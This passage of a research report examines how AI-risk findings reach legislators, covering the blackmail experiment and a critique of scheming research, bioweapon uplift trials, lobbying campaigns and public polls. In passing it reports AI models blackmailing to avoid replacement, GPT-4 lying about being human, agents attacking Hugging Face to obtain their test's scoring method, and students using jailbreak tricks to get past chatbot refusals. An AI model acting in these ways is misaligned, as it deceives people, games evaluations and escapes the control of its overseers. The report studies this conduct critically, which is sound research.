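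The same experiment therefore served as an argument for export controls, government testing and an international ban. This looks like what Boswell calls the symbolic use of research. Before Clark gave evidence, Krishnamoorthi had already told the committee that he was working on a bill to require advanced AI to comply with human values and laws. Goldsmith was supporting a ban that other parliamentarians had already called for. The finding gave them a vivid example and may have made their colleagues pay more attention, but it led them only to make public statements.

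### The comparison with talking apes

In July 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, published *Lessons from a Chimp*, a detailed critique of research on "scheming", in which AI systems are said to pursue misaligned goals covertly and strategically. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

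Those attempts had seemed to be working. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words into new meanings. But they wrote down the most impressive moments and did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped his own chimpanzee would one day interpret for its wild relatives, recorded and counted all of its exchanges with its trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting it to make the right signs. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

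Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research relies too heavily on anecdotes, often lacks proper controls, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in language that implies human motives. One of their examples is GPT-4, an OpenAI model that reportedly hired a worker online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots and lied to him about being human. Later accounts often omit that a researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues also note that many of the researchers know one another and already believe that dangerous AI is close, which makes them more likely to see what they expect.

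Summerfield and colleagues object that the blackmail study's scenario all but determined the outcome. It ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure, as the researchers acknowledged in the study's supplementary material. A model that takes the only available path may be following its instructions or completing a familiar kind of plot. Summerfield and colleagues compare it to an actor who betrays his friends on stage, which is little evidence of how he behaves at home. They suggest running equivalent tests with harmless stories. For example, a model could be told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better. If it wavers between the two, then wavering over a shutdown order may show only that it handles contradictory instructions badly.

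The critique is strongest on frequency. An experiment built to produce blackmail cannot show how common blackmail would be elsewhere, but a listener who hears "96%" without the scenario will probably assume the figure applies generally. The critique is weaker on controls, at least for this study, because the researchers compared versions with and without the threat and the conflict of goals. The actor analogy is also limited, because an actor cannot hurt anyone with a prop knife, while an AI system with access to a real email account could do real harm while playing a part. Real offices give contradictory instructions, so a system that responds to them with threats would be a problem whether or not it has motives.

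Summerfield and colleagues say they want better evidence about scheming because the danger may be serious. They do not claim that future models are unlikely to scheme. A minister could therefore accept their whole critique and still fund more testing, but she would have much less reason to cite the blackmail result as proof that models already want to survive.

The 2026 incidents, in which models reached real systems outside their tests, only partly answer the criticism that the blackmail experiments were artificial. They show that models can take harmful steps against real targets without a story written to tempt them. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get their test's scoring method, not to avoid being replaced. The attack therefore supports the general worry that AI systems may exceed their instructions, but it does not reduce the uncertainty about the blackmail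 rates. Officials have also begun to cite the incidents directly. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack as he prepared an investigation.

### A classroom exercise about pandemics

The evidence on biological weapons began with a much more informal exercise. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a class at MIT in which three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses, pointed to published sources on them, and suggested ways of getting expert work done. They gave most of this information freely, and two of the groups used well-known tricks to get past occasional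 refusals.

The abstract concludes that chatbots "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" once scientists credibly identify such agents, even to people with little or no laboratory training. The body of the paper is more cautious, acknowledging that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, and that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause one if released deliberately. The methods section, near the end, describes the work as a "qualitative classroom exercise" rather than a rigorous experiment. The students had also heard experts discuss the subject beforehand.

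The exercise had no comparison group of similar students given an hour with a search engine alone, so it could not show how much the chatbots added. In the same month, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) described it as an open question whether chatbots taught people about such subjects any better than search engines did. The students also only collected information, which is much less than doing the laboratory work, and none of them tried to make anything.

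Officials took up the danger quickly. In July 2023 Senators Edward Markey and Ted Budd introduced a bill that would have required the US health department to assess whether AI could help someone develop dangerous pathogens. On 25 July a subcommittee of the US Senate (2023) held a hearing on AI regulation. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, said he kept hearing the word "scary" from the public, and that the image of an uncontrolled machine that might create "pandemic-grade viruses" held people's attention. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned the hearing that a lack of knowledge prevents most people from carrying out a biological attack, and that AI might supply that knowledge within two or three years. He drew on Anthropic's work with biosecurity specialists.

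President Biden's executive order followed in October. The models it covered included those that could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or use biological weapons. The order also pushed researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen their orders. Soice and colleagues had recommended screening too, but noted that specialists had known of its importance since 2006. The exercise may have influenced the order, but several people were giving the same warning that summer and the remedy was already available, which fits Kingdon's account of policy windows.

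### What the trials found

RAND, an American research organisation, tried to supply the missing comparison. Its interim report, published in October 2023, left open whether chatbots added anything to what was already online, but The Guardian's headline was that they "could help plan bioweapon attacks". *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) presented the final results three months later. About a dozen small teams had played attackers and written plans, some using a chatbot and the internet and others using the internet alone. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups. The teams with a chatbot did marginally worse, and no team produced a workable plan, according to DailyAI.

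OpenAI published its own study the same month. It asked 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, to find the information needed for a specified kind of misuse. Those who used GPT-4 as well as the internet were slightly more accurate than those who used the internet alone, by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale among the experts and 0.25 among the students. OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift". The researchers applied a stricter threshold for statistical significance because they had measured several outcomes, which made it more likely that one would look impressive by chance. Critics replied that a strict threshold can also hide a real effect.

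Reassuring results can lose their caveats too. RAND stated in the headline of its announcement that current AI did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological weapons attack. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought both organisations had probably overstated their results, because they tested whether people could plan an attack or find information about one, not whether people could create a biological threat.

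The largest published trial to test laboratory work ran in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and paid them to work in a laboratory for eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use chatbots and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The tasks used harmless stand-ins for the steps involved in producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a chatbot. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI supplied models without some of their usual safety filters.

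The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with chatbots completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If two more people in the chatbot group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

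Almost everyone in the trial failed, which left it too small to reliably detect a benefit from chatbots. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The researchers calculated that, at the rates that actually occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

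The other results lean towards chatbots helping somewhat. On the task where most people succeeded, 68.8% of the chatbot group finished, compared with 55.3% of the others, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with chatbots also got further through the intermediate steps, even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that chatbots raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and a modest reduction in success. They chose this analysis after the low success rates had become clear, so it carries less weight than the main outcome.

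Some of the failures happened because the chatbots often gave wrong answers on the hardest design task. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with chatbots became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while people without them became more convinced that chatbots would have helped. An official who has only watched a chatbot answer biology questions is in much the same position as the group without chatbots.

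Politicians could misrepresent this trial by citing 5.2% against 6.6% as proof that chatbots are useless to terrorists, or the factor of 1.4 as proof that they make terrorists 40% more effective. Critics of industry could also point out that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The researchers state, however, that funders had no authority over the design.

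### Why an older null result does not settle the question

If an AI model gave novices substantial help, a newer and more capable one probably would too, unless its developer had added better safeguards. But a newer model might help even if the older one gave no measurable help, so a null result can become outdated as models improve. Mouton said of his own study, as quoted by DailyAI, that the failure of models at the time "doesn't preclude the possibility" that later ones will succeed. The models in the trial of 153 novices dated from mid-2025, and their developers have since released more capable ones.

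People are also learning to use chatbots better. The participants had four hours of training, and 40% of those with chatbots never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. However, heavier users did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. A new model might also help people with some scientific training more than novices, because trained people can recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

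Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks, one of which they simplified. Participants didn't have to acquire materials or combine the steps into one project. The models also had fewer safety filters than the public versions. A real attacker using a newer model would therefore face obstacles that the trial left out.

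In a later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. RAND thus published opposite conclusions about a year apart, and officials could cite whichever suited them. The two do not strictly conflict, because Brent and McKelvey were discussing newer models. But they also relied on the models' answers, as the MIT class had, and the trial suggests that good answers do not reliably lead to good laboratory work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) judged much of the research to be speculative or immature in its methods. Only another trial, with current models and enough participants, could show whether the newer models make a difference.

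### What got lost on the way

Caveats were lost in both cases, though not always at the same point. Clark gave the caveats on the blackmail test, but Krishnamoorthi left them out of his questions, as did peers in their speeches in the Lords. The MIT paper's abstract omitted the most important caveat, so a legislator's aide who read only the first page would not have seen it. RAND's headline shows that a finding that favours the companies can lose its caveats too.

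In the blackmail case, the press quoted rates without the scenario that produced them. Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Goldsmith and the bishop instead told the story without the 84% or 96% figures and without most of the scenario. This may be worse, since a listener cannot tell whether the model resorted to blackmail once or nearly every time. The MIT exercise produced no rate to misquote.

Neither case proves the common view that corrections spread less widely than the original claim, though the blackmail case fits it. Goldsmith spoke six months after the critique appeared but did not mention that the AI Security Institute's own researchers had questioned this kind of evidence. Other peers in the same debate praised the Institute or asked for it to have more power. However, the critique disputed what the experiment meant without showing that it had gone wrong, so Goldsmith had no error to correct.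 RAND widely publicised its null result on biological weapons. To show that the alarming claim spread further, researchers would have to count how often officials cited each one and adjust for the alarming claim having come first.

There is no public sign that any of these legislators later qualified their statements. Most had little to retract, because what they said was roughly true, though incomplete. Parliaments can correct the record when a minister gives a wrong figure, but they have no equivalent procedure for when a speaker describes a real experiment and omits that its victim was fictional.

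## What persuades legislators who are briefed on AI risk?

Stories and expert information seem to interest legislators about equally, and many who accept a personal briefing sign a public statement afterwards. The evidence is limited, however. The one large experiment on AI messages measured clicks and webinar attendance, and the longest record of briefings comes from a campaign with no comparison group. Neither tested whether an alarming research finding changes how a legislator votes.

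### An experiment with 7,300 emails

In late 2021 Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, two political scientists at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislative offices, inviting them to a webinar on AI policy that December. They randomly assigned each office one of six versions of the email (Schiff and Schiff 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*).

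The narrative emails told a story, the expert emails gave neutral facts and a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each type came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics. According to Schiff and Schiff, the stories included one about the growing rivalry between the United States and China and one about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition.

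The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on the material, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and narratives raised it by 34%. The ethics versions did as well as the competition versions with both parties.

These are relative increases, so their practical size depends on how many offices responded to the control email. If 5% did, and each type of email went to a third of the offices, engagement would be 6.4% with expert information and 6.7% with a narrative. The difference of 0.3 percentage points would have a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 points. On those assumptions, the experiment could have missed a real advantage of up to about a fifth for either type of email.

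Some of the increase over the control group may also be due to where the links led, since a story or a fact sheet gives a busy aide more reason to click than an organisation's home page does.

The experiment did not compare the influence of experts with that of the public. The same think tank sent every email, so even offices that read about the arrest were hearing from specialists. A fairer test of the public's influence would have told some offices what their voters thought about AI. The emails also did not present a contested result along with the objections to it. Engagement with the emails shows at most that an office paid attention, which is the first step in a policy response.

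Legislatures with more staff and resources responded more, as did those in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. This is a problem for anyone who wants to inform legislators cheaply, because the offices with the least support were less likely to respond.

The politics of AI have also changed since 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) reports that Democratic state legislators now share bill language and information about industry lobbying in a private chat called "Frontier AI Legislators". Political funds that favour lighter regulation are spending record amounts against state candidates who want tougher rules. A legislator who opens a think tank's email today may already have allies, opponents and a position to defend.

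### Briefings in the UK Parliament

ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, uses the more laborious method of briefing lawmakers. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 introductory briefings she gave for the group between September 2024 and February 2026. Only 14 were for staff alone. About 42% of the briefings were with MPs, 35% with members of the House of Lords and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

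ControlAI asked each parliamentarian to support a short statement. It opens with the fact that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The rest is a claim that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and a call for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

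By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 of them at Westminster, according to an evaluation by lgonza and a co-author. They also report that about 48.5% of the parliamentarians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. García Martínez had earlier reported a rate of one in three in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). If she and the evaluators counted in the same way, more than half of the people ControlAI met later must have signed.

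The evaluators declared a conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on the draft. The evaluators conclude that donors should give ControlAI more money. Outsiders can count public signatures but cannot easily check the sign-up rate.

Signing the statement also commits a parliamentarian to less than it may seem. The statement attributes the warning about extinction to other people, so someone could sign it because the scientists' concern seemed to justify regulation, without thinking extinction likely. It also asks only for regulation that the government has already promised. When ControlAI first showed the statement to MPs and staff, they said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", so the campaign still did better than insiders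 expected.

The campaign has contributed to one formal proposal. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a supporter of ControlAI, tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened large-scale harm. Eleven other MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The Commons had not considered it when the evaluators wrote in May.

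### Why did they sign?

Expert opinion was central to ControlAI's briefings, and most of it came from outside the organisation. García Martínez trained in economics and international affairs, and she writes that she could not have made a convincing case on her own authority that AI poses an extinction risk. So she showed parliamentarians the list of scientists and company heads who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and they recognised names such as Bill Gates. She also used an experiment in which AI models appeared to scheme against their developers, a type of research that Summerfield and colleagues criticised.

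García Martínez also brought polls and recent newspaper articles to these briefings because she thought parliamentarians would engage more with an issue that mattered to their constituents. The parliamentarians often asked to keep the articles. Because the briefings combined expert and public opinion, the sign-up rate cannot show how much each contributed.

Personal contact may have mattered as much as either, and a patient 45-minute meeting might win legislators' signatures for many causes. She found that 80–85% of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, and that many had few staff to research it. Several said that technology firms often lobbied them about its benefits, and that they welcomed a meeting where they could ask basic questions.

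Peer example probably helped too. García Martínez recalls that the first supporters were the hardest to recruit because they had no colleagues to point to. After about 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing her to others, and meetings became easier to arrange. Evidence from outside AI supports this. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* reports that Zelizer's briefings also changed the behaviour of the briefed legislators' office mates.

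The evaluators' figures suggest that some support came from outside the meetings. ControlAI held just over 160 meetings. Even if each had been with a different undecided parliamentarian, a sign-up rate of 48.5% would account for only about 80 of the 125 signatures. The other 45 or so signatories must have signed without a meeting or before theirs started. Some may have answered an email from ControlAI, and others may have heard about the campaign from a colleague.

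Parliamentarians who agree to a meeting about extinction risk from AI are also unlikely to be typical of Parliament. Some were already worried, and others had an interest in computing or a child who worked in technology. A better test would randomly split parliamentarians who had agreed to a briefing into two groups, brief one first, and compare them before the second was briefed. ControlAI could then see how many would have signed anyway. This would still measure the effect of the whole meeting, so isolating the effect of expertise would require briefings that differed only in who gave them or what evidence they contained.

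Pressure from voters seems to have led directly to few new supporters. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, and lgonza and the co-author credit them with about 5 to 10 signatures, counting only direct effects. García Martínez thinks the emails also made the problem more salient to MPs, so they may have led some to accept meetings that were then credited for their signatures. Members of the House of Lords have no constituents, which limits what such emails could achieve there.

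The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it near the top for speed of recruitment. It would compare less well on adopted rules. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, launched in 2005, got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs and collected 412 signatures on a parliamentary motion. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years after the launch. The campaigns are hard to compare because climate change was already a familiar issue and signing a motion is easy, but the Big Ask did rely heavily on public pressure and end in a law.

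### Whom ministers meet

ControlAI mostly briefed backbenchers, while AI companies met ministers. In official disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and industry or other pro-AI organisations. Of these, 314 (about five a week) were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting across the whole government.

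At that department, they report 8.7 industry voices for every non-industry voice. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups combined. These figures are not fully consistent, since 314 meetings to 28 is about eleven to one, but industry clearly had much more access by any of these counts.

Meetings don't prove influence, and ministers have good reasons to meet an industry they may regulate. The disclosures also leave out MPs' meetings, special advisers and informal contact. Still, the count fits Culpepper's description of quiet politics. A hundred backbenchers can pressure a minister, but she decides what the government proposes, and most of the specialists she meets may work for the companies.

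### What officials say they believe

Surveys find considerable concern about AI even among officials whom no campaigner has briefed. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. The share who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Given the sample sizes, the 95% confidence interval for this 18-point increase is roughly 12 to 24 percentage points.

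Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's overall effect by 2100. In 2022 they were almost evenly divided over whether it would be good or bad, but by 2023, 55% expected it to be bad and 22% good.

No one can say whether experts or the public caused this shift. Officials could try a chatbot, read scientists' warnings in the newspaper and hear from worried residents within the same few months. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out influences other than ChatGPT.

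Officials worried mostly about social and political harms. Across the two surveys, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 59% more political polarisation. About 72% favoured regulation to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair, but that wording covers problems as different as biased hiring software and misalignment, so an official could support it without accepting any particular research finding.

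More than half of the officials said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. Officials who feel uninformed have reason to listen to a specialist, but they have little reason to seek one out if they don't expect to make decisions about AI soon.

State legislators had expressed similar concerns before ChatGPT. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey to 7,355 of them in December 2021 and received responses from 129 offices. About 65% of respondents said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. Because only about 2% responded, those who did were probably more interested in AI than most legislators. Republicans were also overrepresented, making up 65% of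 the sample compared with 54% of all legislators.

Legislators in the survey also ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. They were also more inclined to listen to members of the public, while Democrats were more inclined to listen to academics, the federal government and international bodies. But on ethical and social questions, both parties ranked academics second on average. This supports the idea that expert opinion influences legislators, though they may say they listen to academics because it sounds responsible.

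### How AI becomes a party issue

Jacobson and colleagues also studied AI laws in three states, and their cases show that the same concern can unite or divide legislators. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican proposed requiring that software used to decide whether defendants stay in jail before trial be free of racial bias. Some legislators denied that such bias existed, and a defence lawyer called the danger theoretical. The sponsor then emphasized secrecy instead, arguing that people should at least be able to see how the software worked. The legislature passed the bill unanimously after the bias requirement was removed.

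Experts were not the main force behind that law. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, helped draft it. The group had a commercial reason to raise doubts about the technology, because software that led to more defendants being released without bail threatened its business.

Legislators responded to the proposed remedy as much as to the problem. In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties agreed that employers should tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, and get their consent. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race, even though it had no enforcement provisions. Two-thirds of the Democrats surveyed preferred formal government regulation of AI, compared with 38% of the Republicans. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that early agreement on weak rules concealed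 a dispute over stronger ones.

Two Colorado bills come closest to a comparison of expert influence. In 2021, civil rights and consumer groups supported a bill on insurers' use of AI, and insurance associations opposed it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics testified or sent statements supporting a bill to restrict facial recognition in schools and policing, and some Republicans voted for it.

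The academics may have helped, but the opposition was also much weaker. Only two witnesses testified against the facial recognition bill, which regulated public bodies rather than private insurers. The cases include only bills that became law, so they leave out any bills that failed despite academics' testimony.

A researcher briefing legislators could conclude from Idaho's example that she should describe a danger in terms neither party already disputes. That may win votes, but it can also change what the law does. The final version of Idaho's law let people inspect the software but didn't require anyone to show that it was fair.

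### When is a warning worth believing?

Legislators who cannot evaluate an AI experiment themselves have to decide whether to trust the person describing it. García Martínez reports that some parliamentarians dismissed company heads' warnings as hype meant to attract investment. This objection is reasonable, and Bayes' rule shows how much weight to give it.

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. A specialist would have a 60% chance of warning her if it were real and a 10% chance if it were not, perhaps because of an honest mistake. In 1,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 100, and the specialist would warn her in 60 of them. It would be absent in the other 900, and he would warn her in 90 of those. Of the 150 warnings, 60 would be correct, so after a warning she should think the chance of danger is 40%.

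A speaker with something to gain might warn a legislator with probability 0.4 even if there were no danger. She would then hear 360 false warnings for every 60 correct ones, so a warning should raise her belief in the danger only to about 14%. The strength of a warning as evidence depends on how much more likely the speaker is to give it when the danger is real than when it is not.

| Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Ratio | Belief after the warning, starting from 10% |
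|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 | 53% |

These probabilities are illustrative, and the legislator would have to guess them. Her conclusion also depends on what she believed beforehand. If she had thought there was only a 1% chance of danger, the specialist's warning would raise her estimate to about 6%. Two reasonable legislators who start with different beliefs could therefore trust the same witness equally and still disagree after hearing him.

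A company head's warning is hard to judge because it can attract investors by making his product sound powerful, but it can also invite regulation. If a legislator thinks he is equally likely to resemble the specialist or the self-interested speaker, the warning should raise her belief from 10% to about 21%. She should give the warning more weight if it supports a rule that would cost his company money, and less if the rule would mostly burden his competitors. Republicans in the state survey valued companies' views more than Democrats did, so the same testimony might persuade Republicans more.

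Academics usually have less money at stake, but they can still have reasons to warn. Some built their careers on the danger, and a campaigner can choose which professors to quote. A warning from a former sceptic is more informative, because he would have been less likely to give it without good evidence. Two specialists like the one in the example would raise the legislator's belief to 80% if they reached their conclusions independently.

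Departing employees can make their warnings more credible by giving something up. García Martínez answered the charge of hype by pointing to current and former staff who had been willing to forfeit millions of dollars in equity to speak out. Few employees would give up that much even if the danger were real, but fewer still would do so if they saw no danger. The last row of the table shows how such a warning, though rare, could be the most persuasive.

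The sacrifice of resigning shows that an employee is sincere, but he may still be wrong. A legislator also has to consider how many people could have resigned. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and each has a 0.2% chance of leaving with a public warning when there is no danger. The chance that at least one leaves is about 86%. If the danger were real and each had a 1% chance, at least one resignation would be almost certain. If the legislator had put the chance of real danger at 10%, learning only that somebody had resigned would raise her estimate to about 11%. On this reasoning, a single resignation like that of Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about human extinction, matters mainly for the evidence he can describe. Ten independent resignations would be much stronger evidence, but colleagues often influence one another.

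Government institutes do not sell models, but a serious danger may help them justify a larger budget, and their dependence on companies for access to models could make them reluctant to publish bad news. An institute is more credible if it decides in advance what result would count as alarming and publishes reassuring results too. The UK AI Security Institute is more credible because its own researchers published the critique of scheming research, which an organisation that wanted only to spread alarm would have had little reason to do.

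Reassurance can be informative for the same reason. If the specialist in the first example had tested the model and given no warning, the legislator should have lowered her belief from 10% to about 5%. Reassurance from a company that always calls its products safe should not change her belief.

Some groups try to reduce the need for trust by showing officials what AI can do. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* reports that the non-profit CivAI has given demonstrations to a multistate group of lawmakers studying AI regulation and to staff at the federal standards agency, and has testified before a Texas House committee. A legislator who sees a system work does not have to take anyone's word that it can, but still relies on the presenter to explain how often it fails and whether it would help a criminal in practice.

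## How worried is the public about AI, and about what?

Most Americans have worried about AI since at least 2023 and want the government to restrain it, but until 2026 few ranked it among the country's main problems. By the November 2026 midterms the issue had become more prominent, largely because of opposition to the data centres that run AI. Much of that opposition seems to be about electricity prices and jobs, which most safety researchers don't study.

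### Concern and support for regulation

Polls about AI may measure concern, support for regulation, or salience (how important people think the issue is compared with others), and a high level of one doesn't imply a high level of the others. For example, someone may worry about AI but oppose new rules because she distrusts the government.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The poll ran from 24 to 28 September 2026 and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Asked about the pace of AI development in the United States, 64% said it was too fast and 8% said it was too slow. Another 27% said it was about right, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Among Democrats, 76% said it was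 too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans.

Seven months earlier, the figure had been almost the same. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a survey from 17 to 23 February, 63% said too quickly, 2% too slowly and 19% at about the right pace. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between the two polls, but the polls are too different to show whether concern rose or fell. In Pew's survey, 16% said they were not sure, while the three answers in the September poll add up to 99%. Excluding those who were not sure, 75% of Pew's respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly.

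Polls that repeat the same question give better evidence of change. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 63% of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. The rise, which came before the incidents of 2026, is probably real if the earlier poll was about the same size, because the margin of error on the change would then be roughly 4 points.

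Support for regulation is about as widespread as concern. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans agreed. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

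Support for stopping development depends heavily on the wording. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. The same person could support a conditional pause, which sounds temporary and reasonable, but reject a complete stop, which sounds permanent.

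Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In the Fox poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well, and that those who chose a party split almost evenly. A legislator can therefore be confident that most voters want caution, but not that they want a particular law or would credit her party for passing it.

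### Did 3% or 56% of voters care?

The clearest polls on how much AI matters to voters came just before and after the November 2026 elections, and they seem to contradict each other. Only 3% of voters in an October NBC poll named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

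Both figures can be right, because people picked one issue in the October poll but rated each issue separately in the exit poll. A voter who cared about data centres but cared more about prices would be missing from the 3% and could still be among the 56%.

People also rate many issues highly when asked about each one separately. In exit poll results published by CBS News (2026), about nine in ten voters called corruption a major factor, and roughly as many said the same of the cost of living. The 56% figure is modest by comparison. When voters had to choose one top issue, they put the economy first and democracy second. The Free Press Journal also mentions a Marquette poll in which Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

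Officials care about how many people would change their vote over the issue, which neither question measures. The 3% is probably too low, because someone who puts prices first may still vote against a candidate who welcomes a data centre. The 56% is probably too high, because many of those voters would have chosen the same party anyway. The 23% who called the issue "crucial" may be a better guide, though they could have said the same of several other issues.

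Reason, a libertarian magazine that defends data centres, nonetheless concluded that they mattered a great deal. It pointed out that almost nobody would have named them as the top issue in 2024, and argued that anger about them added to anger about high prices. But it acknowledged that Democrats who advertised against data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggested that the issue no longer set Democrats apart, because Republican candidates had turned against data centres too.

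Voters decided 41 local measures on data centres that day and chose restrictions in nearly all of them. This is strong evidence of opinion, because people were casting real votes. It is weak evidence of salience, because everyone who turned up was asked the question, including those who had never thought about it.

### What a joint question can tell a legislator

News organisations described the exit poll question differently. The Free Press Journal's account refers to "AI and data centers", while CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) refers to "AI data centers". *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, refers only to data centres. A legislator who reads only the first account could take the result as a mandate to regulate AI models, while one who reads only the third would think the result was about buildings.

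If voters answered yes when either AI or data centres mattered a lot to them, the 56% does not show how many cared about AI itself. For example, if data centres mattered a lot to 50% of voters, AI could have mattered a lot to anywhere from 6% to 56%. If voters thought the question was only about data centres, it did not measure concern about AI at all.

She can be more confident about data centres, because pollsters have also asked about them separately. In NPR's *A new poll shows what voters are thinking* (2026), 58% of voters expected building data centres to have a negative impact on the country. Nazzaro and Frazin report that 76% of voters in the exit poll would oppose a new one in their own community. Supporting a data centre in her district would be a political risk.

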